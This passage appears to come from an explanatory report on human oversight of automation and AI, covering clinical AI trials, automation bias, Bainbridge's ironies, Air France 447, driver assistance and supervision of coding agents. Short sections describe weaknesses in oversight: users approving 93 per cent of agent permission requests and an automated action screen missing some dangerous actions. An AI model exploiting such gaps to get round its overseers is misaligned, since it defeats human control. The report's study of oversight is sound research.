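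Xu and colleagues also tried showing each person the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where the AI was least confident. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7. But most of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, where people gained 17.4 points. Where the AI was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, which could be chance. People had mainly adopted the AI's correct answers and had not become clearly better at catching its mistakes.

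Another method split each question into parts and sent people the parts on which the AI was unsure. This helped with some long documents and factual searches, but failed completely at detecting deception. When people had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the program produced questions about gardening and none about the AI's behavior.

We can infer little about experts from these results, because the participants had no special training and some questions came from graduate-level science. A different AI might also make different mistakes, and GPT-5-mini may have seen some of the public questions during training. There is some evidence that combining answers works better when people and AI are closer in ability. In a 2025 study by Jain and colleagues, which used factual questions and which Xu and colleagues drew on to plan their own study, the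 AI scored 87.7 per cent, people 80.6 and the combination 89.3.

### Doctors who review every answer

Trials with doctors come closer to high-stakes work, though most use written cases instead of patients. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases using their usual references, with or without GPT-4. It is one of several randomised trials of open-ended diagnosis, though Sánchez calls it the only one. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared ways for doctors and AI to work together. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested GPT-5's advice on complex kidney cases with 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists.

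| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85%, in two ways of working | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials scored answers differently, so only figures in the same row can be compared. In the kidney trial, an answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the participant's top three. But in every row, doctors using AI scored higher than doctors without it and lower than the AI alone. The doctors' gain from using AI in Goh's trial was small enough to be due to chance.

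In the kidney trial, much of the possible benefit was lost because participants often kept a wrong answer after seeing GPT-5's correct one. Participants first answered alone and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but they corrected only 85 of these. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after bad advice. This understates how often bad advice misled participants, because the 69 appear to be all of the initially correct answers, including many for which GPT-5's advice was also correct.

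The participants with AI also started from a lower level, with 25.4 per cent of their first answers right, against 37.2 per cent in the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew that help was coming, or the difference may be chance. Either way, the 20-point gap between the groups is a fairer measure of the benefit than the 32-point rise from the participants' own first answers, because that rise may partly reflect their weak start.

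Doctors in other experiments were much easier to mislead. Sánchez reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers. This is automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not report it. Ten British readers in another small study showed the second form. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had failed to mark was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it.

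Both studies contained far more machine errors than a hospital would normally see, so they show that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice. In a further experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

Overrulings are harder to judge in ordinary practice, because the hospital has no confirmed diagnoses to check them against. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the program had not found, 54 per cent of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot, according to both the radiologist and the program. Many of those overrulings may have been mistakes, but 54 per cent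 is not an error rate, because treatment can clear a clot within that time and patients who have a second scan may be unusual.

Radiologists in the same hospitals rejected 30 per cent of the program's positive findings at first and 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have become complacent and checked less. Only a reliable check on whether the radiologist or the program was right in each disagreement could show which explanation is correct.

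Better treatment plans do not always improve patients' health either. In a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics, staff with an AI assistant wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failures within 14 days did not change significantly, according to ReachMD's *Generative AI Decision Support in Kenyan Primary Care Trial* (2026). *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* reports that health workers at two Nigerian clinics changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients after AI feedback. The workers liked the advice, but comparisons with doctors who saw the same patients, and with laboratory tests, showed no significant improvement on average.

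### Dividing the cases beforehand

A hospital can also decide in advance how much human attention each case gets. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and his team found that AI help did not, on average, improve how 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The radiologists had given the AI's advice too little weight. According to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he then suggested that the AI read the cases it is confident about, that doctors read the rest, and that doctors see the AI's advice only when they are unsure. This avoids many disagreements, but it requires an AI whose confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and GPT-5-mini's was not.

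Only three of the 106 experiments in the older meta-analysis tested a fixed division of the work, and their combined result was inconclusive. Much better evidence now comes from the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

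The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. So a person still read every mammogram, and the AI's score decided only which ones got a second reader. Breast radiologists are in short supply, as Lund University notes, so needing fewer second readings is valuable in itself.

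| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload, relative to standard screening | 100% | 56% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught, and specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly cleared. The trial was designed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. It met that target, since the plausible range for the change ran from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise, but it did not prove that the rate fell.

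The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* lists 53,043 women in the group screened with AI and 52,872 in the group screened without it. For groups of these sizes, the rates correspond to about 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 265 without, followed by about 82 and 93 interval cancers. AI-supported screening therefore found some 75 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of the gap. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers would not have become apparent within two years. Some were probably dangerous cancers caught early, while others might never have caused harm. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women were treated unnecessarily, so its results do not show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

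The trial shows that AI can improve a screening programme while reducing radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. It does not show whether radiologists and AI together are more accurate than AI alone, because no group had its mammograms read only by AI. The trial also changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the division of cases alone.

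Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did include AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that one radiologist with AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. Neither arrangement was statistically inferior to two radiologists. The radiologist and the AI together therefore found more cancers than the AI did alone, which is consistent with synergy. But a programme can also find more cancers by recalling more healthy women for tests, so detection figures alone do not show that the combination was more accurate.

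Some programs already work without a specialist's check. Sánchez describes a trial of one that looks for eye damage in people with diabetes. Among 900 patients, it detected 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. Thirteen missed cases in 100 might be too many in a clinic where a specialist would otherwise examine every patient, but the program could still find most cases where patients would otherwise go unexamined.

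A fixed division of work works only as long as the machine behaves as it did when people chose the rule. *Performance across different versions* compared an older and a newer release of the kind of software used in MASAI, on the same mammograms. The older release gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. Although this is an improvement, a rule such as "two readers for a score of 10" no longer has the same effect after the update, so the hospital has to check again how many cancers and how much work each reader will get.

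### What accuracy leaves out

About 8 in every 1,000 women in the AI group of the MASAI trial were diagnosed with breast cancer, either at screening or in the interval afterwards. A program that declared every mammogram clear would have been right 99.2 per cent of the time without finding a single cancer. A missed cancer and a false alarm lower accuracy equally, although a missed cancer can kill and a false alarm usually means more tests and some worry. Sensitivity and specificity measure these errors separately, but somebody still has to decide how many false alarms to accept to find one more cancer.

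Severe errors may also be too rare for a trial to detect. If a machine makes none in $n$ independent cases, its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about $3/n$, because at that rate a run of $n$ cases would contain none about 5 per cent of the time. After 1,000 cases without a severe error, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year would see about 300 severe errors. Having a person review every case might be worthwhile just to catch these errors, even if it lowered average accuracy somewhat, but the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that the person would catch them.

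Average accuracy can also fall when conditions change. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false alarms, according to Sánchez. Doctors using it hadn't known this because they saw one alert at a time, and a single false alarm looks the same whether the program is wrong one time in ten or nine times in ten. To measure the error rate, someone had to add up the results across thousands of patients, which is a different job from approving or rejecting each alert.

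People sometimes disagree about what the machine should predict accurately. Sánchez recounts an audit of an American program that selected patients for extra care, using past spending on each patient as a measure of illness. Less money had gone to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the program selected too few Black patients, although it did what its developers had trained it to do. When the auditors replaced cost with a direct measure of illness in a simulation, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A doctor reviewing the program's choices one by one would have had little chance of noticing the pattern, and a more accurate forecast of spending would not have corrected it. The hospital first had to decide whether extra care should go to the patients likely to cost the most or to the most ill.

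## Monitoring a machine and taking over when it fails

A radiologist who checks a program's readings has a new scan to judge each time, but a pilot watching an autopilot has nothing to correct for hours and may then have to fly an aircraft the autopilot has just stopped controlling. This transfer of active control from the machine to the person during a task is called a takeover.

### Bainbridge's ironies

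*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why takeover is hard. Lisanne Bainbridge was a British psychologist who studied chemical plants and other industrial processes. She observed that designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable, and then leave the operators an arbitrary collection of rare and difficult tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

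Automation also removes the practice that these tasks require. An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again, and cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. People also take over mostly when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

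Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. An operator also needs to know how the plant has been running recently. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who must take over at once starts with almost no such knowledge.

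Monitoring a machine is no easier than taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings does not guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

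Bainbridge saw a deeper problem when a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough. She called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task", because the operator has no standard for checking its decisions and can only judge whether they look broadly acceptable.

She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the fault is too large to control. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

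Bainbridge's paper was mostly argument, with few measurements of its own. Later experiments support some of it better than the rest.

### How well people watch reliable machines

The attention problem is usually called complacency, which means checking a generally reliable machine less often than its failures warrant. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 people watched three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, overlooking one target and raising one false alarm. The overlooked target was caught by 34 per cent of participants, and the false alarm, which at least gave them something to look at, by 67 per cent.

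People can also get worse at catching failures the longer they monitor a system. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) reports that more people caught a failure in the first 10 minutes of a half-hour session than in the last 10. This was true when they monitored a simple task, or a complex task alongside several others. People who monitored only the complex task were equally likely to catch the failure in either period, perhaps because it kept them busier.

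The evidence is mixed on whether people watch a machine less carefully as it becomes more reliable. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays that were right 70, 85 and 95 per cent of the time. How well they detected failures hardly changed with reliability, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays. Since each person watched all three at once, they may have formed one opinion of the whole system. The result is therefore weak evidence about how someone monitors a single machine that almost never fails over many years. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites work suggesting that operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours underestimate the chance of an error.

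Employers cannot assume that adding a second person to monitor a machine will catch more failures. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, pairs sharing the task detected no more failures than one person alone, because each member made less effort. Pairs did better only when both members expected feedback on their own performance. The result does not show that a second airline pilot is useless, since pilots have separate duties and can question each other.

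Experiencing failures in training can also help people monitor a machine. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated plant. Some experienced alarms failing to sound, while others were only told this could happen. The first group later checked the alarms more carefully and overlooked fewer faults. But they were just as likely as the others to follow a wrong diagnosis from the system, so learning to distrust one function did not carry over to another.

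### The four steps of a takeover

A person who takes over has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and then do it. The takeover succeeds only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} \leq t_{\text{available}}$$

Suppose a car with driver assistance is travelling at 108 kilometres per hour, or 30 metres a second, and fails to react to a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead. Full braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, so it needs 64 metres to stop. The reaction times below are invented.

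| | Watching the road | Looking at a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the lorry | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Understanding that the car is not braking | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Deciding to brake instead of steering | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Moving a foot to the brake | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Distance covered before braking | 45 m | 105 m |
| Outcome | Stops 41 m short of the lorry | Hits it at 59 km/h |

A two-second delay can turn an uneventful stop into a serious crash. Designers can add a warning to help the driver notice a problem sooner, but the driver still has to work out what is wrong. Aircraft crews usually have more time than drivers, but the faults they face are often much harder to understand.

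What people notice depends on what they can see and feel of the machine's behavior. In a study of how people detect problems in flight, van den Eijkel and colleagues (2025) stressed the importance of back-driven controls, which move in the pilot's hands as the autopilot steers. They also found that flying by hand did not necessarily help people detect problems that the displays did not show, so manual flying does not replace an instrument that shows the fault.

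Bainbridge concluded that people cannot handle failures that develop within a few seconds, so the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant.

### Fewer failures and fewer rescues

A more reliable machine may leave people less able to rescue it, but it can still be safer. If a machine fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and people rescue a share $r$ of its failures, then

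$$\text{accidents per use} = p(1-r)$$

Compare two machines over 10 million uses. The failure and rescue rates are invented.

| | Older machine | Newer machine |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share rescued | 56% | 24% |
| Accidents | 440 | 76 |
| Accidents per 100,000 uses | 4.4 | 0.76 |

When the newer machine fails, an accident follows 76 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for the older one. An investigator who looked only at failures would correctly conclude that the newer machine had made people worse at their jobs, but would miss that passengers are almost six times as likely to have an accident with the older machine, because it fails more often. Even if nobody ever took over when the newer machine failed, it would have only 1 accident per 100,000 uses.

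The older machine would be safer only if people rescued more than 92.4 per cent of its failures. That could happen where failures are slow and obvious, such as when a machine jams. Training is still worthwhile with the newer machine, because raising the share of its failures that people rescue back to 56 per cent would prevent another 32 accidents. The comparison assumes that people use both machines equally often. If people travelled six times as much because of the newer machine, there would be slightly more accidents in total than with the older one.

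### How much of the task the machine does

The amount of work a machine takes over may matter as much as its reliability. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the machine works but makes it worse when the machine fails. They compare this to a tall tree, which falls further than a short one. The degree is higher when the machine handles later stages of the task or does more of the work within a stage.

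A 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch combined 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects performance. It used a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls. When the automation worked, performance tended to rise with more automation, with an average correlation of 0.51. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, performance tended to fall with more automation, with an average correlation of −0.34 across nine of the experiments. People also tended to know less about what was going on when more was automated, but the results were inconsistent across experiments.

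The effect looked strongest in six experiments that compared a version of a machine that only gathered and analysed information with one that also chose what to do. The correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, since the others had no comparable measure of that performance. The same three researchers ran both. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of them, in which people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of three aids. Designers often conclude that people should keep choosing the action themselves if they may have to take over. Although this evidence is limited, the idea is plausible, because someone who chooses has to stay familiar with the situation.

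Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments predict what happens in complex workplaces. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers cannot deduce how a complex system will behave from results with simple ones. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts in a realistic simulation. Wickens and colleagues reply that their claim is about what happens when automation fails, so only an experiment that includes suitable failures could refute it. They therefore do not accept their critics' failure to find an effect of the degree of automation as a proper test. The 18 experiments give designers reason to worry about breakdowns, but they are not enough to predict how a trained crew will cope with one.

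A backup aid protects people only if it does not fail together with the system it backs up. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined people doing a simulated air traffic control task with two aids: highlighting of aircraft that might collide, and more advanced automation. When the highlighting worked, it could help people catch a failure of the advanced automation. When both failed, people did worse, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to show them where to look.

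Recent work by Tobias Rieger, Dietrich Manzey and others examines the opposite mistake, intervening when a reliable machine is right. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on that work, suggests that people overrule good advice partly because they feel responsible and want to contribute. It recommends that machines show their confidence as low, medium or high. This recommendation applies to advice more than to takeover, because an operator waiting for a rare failure needs some warning of it, and the display will not provide one if it shows high confidence when the machine is wrong.

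### What happens to pilots' skills

Two studies of airline pilots support different parts of Bainbridge's argument. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation the pilots could use. Most pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental work that computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step of the route and recognising a failed instrument.

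Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann found in 2016 that manual control can deteriorate too. They had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Differences in recent practice probably explain the gap, though the kind of pilot who chooses each job might also contribute.

These results are compatible if pilots keep a basic level of routine control for a long time but lose precision and the less practised mental skills sooner. Hand-flying on a clear day would then be poor preparation for an instrument failure at night, because it mainly exercises the skill that lasts. Pilots also need to practise working out what has failed.

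### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. The French accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight's last minutes from the flight recorders and published their final report in 2012. The times are in Coordinated Universal Time on 1 June.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:02 | The captain leaves the cockpit to rest. Two co-pilots remain. |
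| 02:08 | They turn slightly left to avoid bad weather and reduce speed a little. |
| 02:10:05 | Ice crystals block the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnects and the autothrust follows. One co-pilot says he has the controls and pulls the nose up. A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 02:10:16 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 02:10:51 | The aircraft has climbed from 35,000 to about 37,500 feet and is losing speed. The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot flying sets high power and keeps pulling the nose up. |
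| 02:11:37 | The other co-pilot takes control, but the first takes it back almost at once. |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is back at about 35,000 feet and falling at some 10,000 feet per minute. At about this time the stall warning stops. |
| 02:12 | The crew say they have no valid indications. The pilot flying briefly lowers the nose, and the stall warning returns. |
| 02:13:32 | The pilot flying says they are about to reach 10,000 feet. Soon afterwards, both co-pilots move their controls at the same time. |
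| 02:14:28 | The recording ends as the aircraft hits the Atlantic. Everyone on board dies. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The A330 normally prevents pilots from stalling it, but its computers had lost reliable speed data and switched to a mode without that protection. The crew therefore had to fly by hand at an altitude where the aircraft needs gentle handling.

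The pilots noticed immediately that the autopilot had disconnected, and within 11 seconds one of them said that the speed readings were missing. But they did not carry out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and nobody said aloud that the aircraft was stalling. The takeover failed at the second step, understanding. The pilots had four minutes and 23 seconds before impact, but the aircraft left its safe flying range in less than one minute, so most of that time came after the easy chance to recover had passed.

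Bainbridge had asked for systems that fail obviously, but the design of the stall warning made the situation harder to understand. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of the airflow as invalid and silenced the warning, so it stopped when the stall became very severe. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again and the warning returned. A confused pilot could easily have concluded that he had made things worse.

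The second co-pilot also could not feel that his colleague was still pulling back, because the Airbus control sticks do not move together. When the captain came in, he had less than three minutes to work out what had happened. He had none of the background that Bainbridge's plant operators spent up to half an hour acquiring.

The investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in manual handling at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed there. This was a gap in their training rather than a skill lost through relying on the autopilot. Pilots can manage such a failure, since other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and landed safely, but these cases draw less attention than accidents.

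### Whether AI weakens doctors' skills

Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues looked for a similar loss of skill in medicine. Their study, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, covered four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help endoscopists find growths in the bowel. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the endoscopist used the AI. Endoscopists measure their work partly by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

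The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 examinations.

| | Examinations | Share finding an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
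| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5. One explanation is that endoscopists became used to the AI's marks on the screen and searched less carefully when the marks were absent. If so, they lost a habit of attention, which can happen faster than losing a skill learned over 2,000 examinations.

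But the study did not randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI over the whole period, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first three months and 1,382 in the second three, and busier endoscopists may have been more tired or hurried. The detection rate was 28.4 per cent before AI arrived and 25.3 per cent with it. Earlier trials had usually found that such AI raises detection, so the lower rate also points to a change in workload or patients. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but could not adjust for every other difference between the two periods.

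The study supports measuring detection without AI from time to time, but it is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose. A better study would have some endoscopists work with the AI for a year and others without it, then compare how both groups perform unaided. It should also check whether any loss disappears after a few weeks of unaided work.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues more broadly that better AI weakens oversight because reviewers do less of the work themselves. It cites GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65 per cent. An early version of GPT-4 scored 39 per cent in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94 per cent. This improvement in the machines does not show that people became worse. It does illustrate Bainbridge's impossible task, since an expert who knows fewer of the answers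 than the machine cannot check them all from memory. The expert may still be able to check a calculation, run a test or look up a source, which often takes less knowledge than producing the answer.

### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Car makers have taken two approaches to the takeover problem. Driver assistance steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over at any moment. A driverless car does all the driving within its permitted area. If it cannot continue, it must stop safely without relying on anyone inside.

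Driver assistance gives the driver the task that Bainbridge thought people could not do, but research on how drivers respond to it is less uniform than her argument suggests. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on, and some found that their mental workload was about the same as in manual driving.

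Crash records show what can happen when drivers look away. In April 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. In 211 of the 467 crashes it examined in detail, the front of the Tesla hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The agency concluded that the system's checks on drivers were too weak for the freedom it gave them. The investigation studied only crashes, so it did not show how often drivers had prevented one.

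Some cars check whether drivers are paying attention by measuring the small forces their hands apply to the steering wheel. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can defeat this by fixing an object to the wheel. Cameras that track the driver's eyes are harder to fool, but a person can look at the road while thinking about something else.

The overall safety benefit of driver assistance is uncertain. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reported in 2024 that it had found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes, but that automatic emergency braking did prevent them. Emergency braking leaves the driver in charge for the whole journey and acts only when a crash is close, so the driver does not have to supervise it.

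The evidence for driverless cars is better, although most of it comes from one company, Waymo. In 2025, its researchers published a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January of that year. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar roads. The plausible range was wide, from 39 to 99 per cent, because such crashes are rare. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re counted claims over 25.3 million miles.

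| Insurance claims | Waymo's cars | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to property | 9 | 78 |
| Injury | 2 | 26 |

Waymo's results show that a car can be much safer than the average human driver without anyone ready to take the wheel. The results come from cities and roads that Waymo chose, and they may not carry over to icy country roads or to another company's cars. Waymo's researchers also had to estimate how human drivers would have done in the same places. The results do not show that a driverless car is safer than a car with driver assistance, because the two kinds of system mostly cover different journeys and no large study has compared them on the same roads.

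Driverless cars still make mistakes that a human driver would find obvious. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had illegally passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. A software fault can affect every car at once, but a repair can also fix every car, whereas a careless human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving.

People still supervise Waymo's cars remotely. A car that meets a confusing set of roadworks can send a question to a remote worker about which way to go, and it waits or keeps driving cautiously until it gets an answer. The worker gives advice and does not steer. This avoids the hardest part of a takeover, because the car stays in control while the person works out what is happening. An aircraft cannot stop in the air to wait for advice, so designers cannot copy this arrangement directly in aviation.

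### Supervising software agents

Programmers now face a milder version of the same problem. A software agent can read files, write code and run commands for many minutes at a time. The programmer can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong.

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it in about 750 sessions did so over 40 per cent of the time. Experienced users had moved from approving actions to watching for trouble, and they interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

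Anthropic sees this as a sensible change of strategy, and it may be, because experienced users know which tasks are likely to go wrong and can check the results instead of each command. But users may interrupt to add an instruction or because the agent is slow, not only to stop a mistake, and the study does not count the harmful actions that users overlooked. The users who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

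Having a person approve every action offers less protection than it appears to. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. The rate does not prove that users had stopped reading, because it would also be high if most requests were harmless. But if one request in 1,000 would do real damage, someone who answers 100 a day would meet a damaging one every ten days on average, after accepting about 900 others. That person can approve it without noticing what it would do, just as Bainbridge's operators could copy numbers into a log without noticing what they were.

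Anthropic responded by having another program screen the actions and block those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. In the company's own test, the program missed 17 per cent of a small sample of real actions that it should have blocked. This is better than human approval only if users would have missed more of the same actions, and Anthropic did not publish a comparison.

Unlike pilots, people who use software agents can often undo the machine's actions. If an agent works on a copy of the files, the user can inspect the finished changes and discard them, so there is no need to catch a mistake as it happens. Requests for approval are more useful before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a database. If users see only these requests, they come up rarely enough to be reviewed carefully.

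## When a machine is allowed to overrule the person

A takeover gives control to the person, but some aircraft have systems that act against what the pilot is doing, usually because the pilot seems about to hit something or lose control. The table lists four such systems, from least to most restrictive. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wings meet the air.

| System | What it senses | What triggers it | What it does | How the pilot can stop it |
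|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS, on airliners | Distance and height of nearby aircraft | In cruise, another aircraft about 35 seconds away | Orders a climb or a descent, which the pilot flies | By not flying it, which the rules allow only if obeying would be unsafe |
| Flight envelope protection, on Airbus airliners | Speed, bank, load on the wings and angle of attack | A command that would pass a safe limit | Holds the aircraft at the limit | By switching off the units that supply air data |
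| Auto GCAS, on F-16 and F-35 fighters | Position, speed and direction, compared with a stored map of the terrain | The last moment at which an automatic pull-up would clear the ground | Rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up | With an override switch on the stick |
| MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX as first built | Angle of attack, from one sensor | A high reading with the flaps up and the autopilot off | Tilts the horizontal tail to push the nose down, repeatedly | For a few seconds with the trim switches, or for good with two cut-out switches |

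### Collision-avoidance instructions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their height. It works out the distance from the delay in the reply and divides that distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left before the aircraft meet. Two aircraft 13 kilometres apart and closing at 365 metres a second have about 36 seconds. The crew first hear a warning of traffic and then, if the danger persists, an order called a resolution advisory.

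The two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. According to FAA training slides, the program picks a direction that will separate the aircraft by 300 to 700 feet. If both directions would work, it picks the one that keeps the aircraft from crossing each other's altitude. To avoid needless orders, it gives none when the other aircraft will pass far enough to the side.

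TCAS overrules the pilot only through a rule, since it does not move the controls. Under guidance from IATA, the airlines' association, the pilot must disengage the autopilot and follow the TCAS advisory, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

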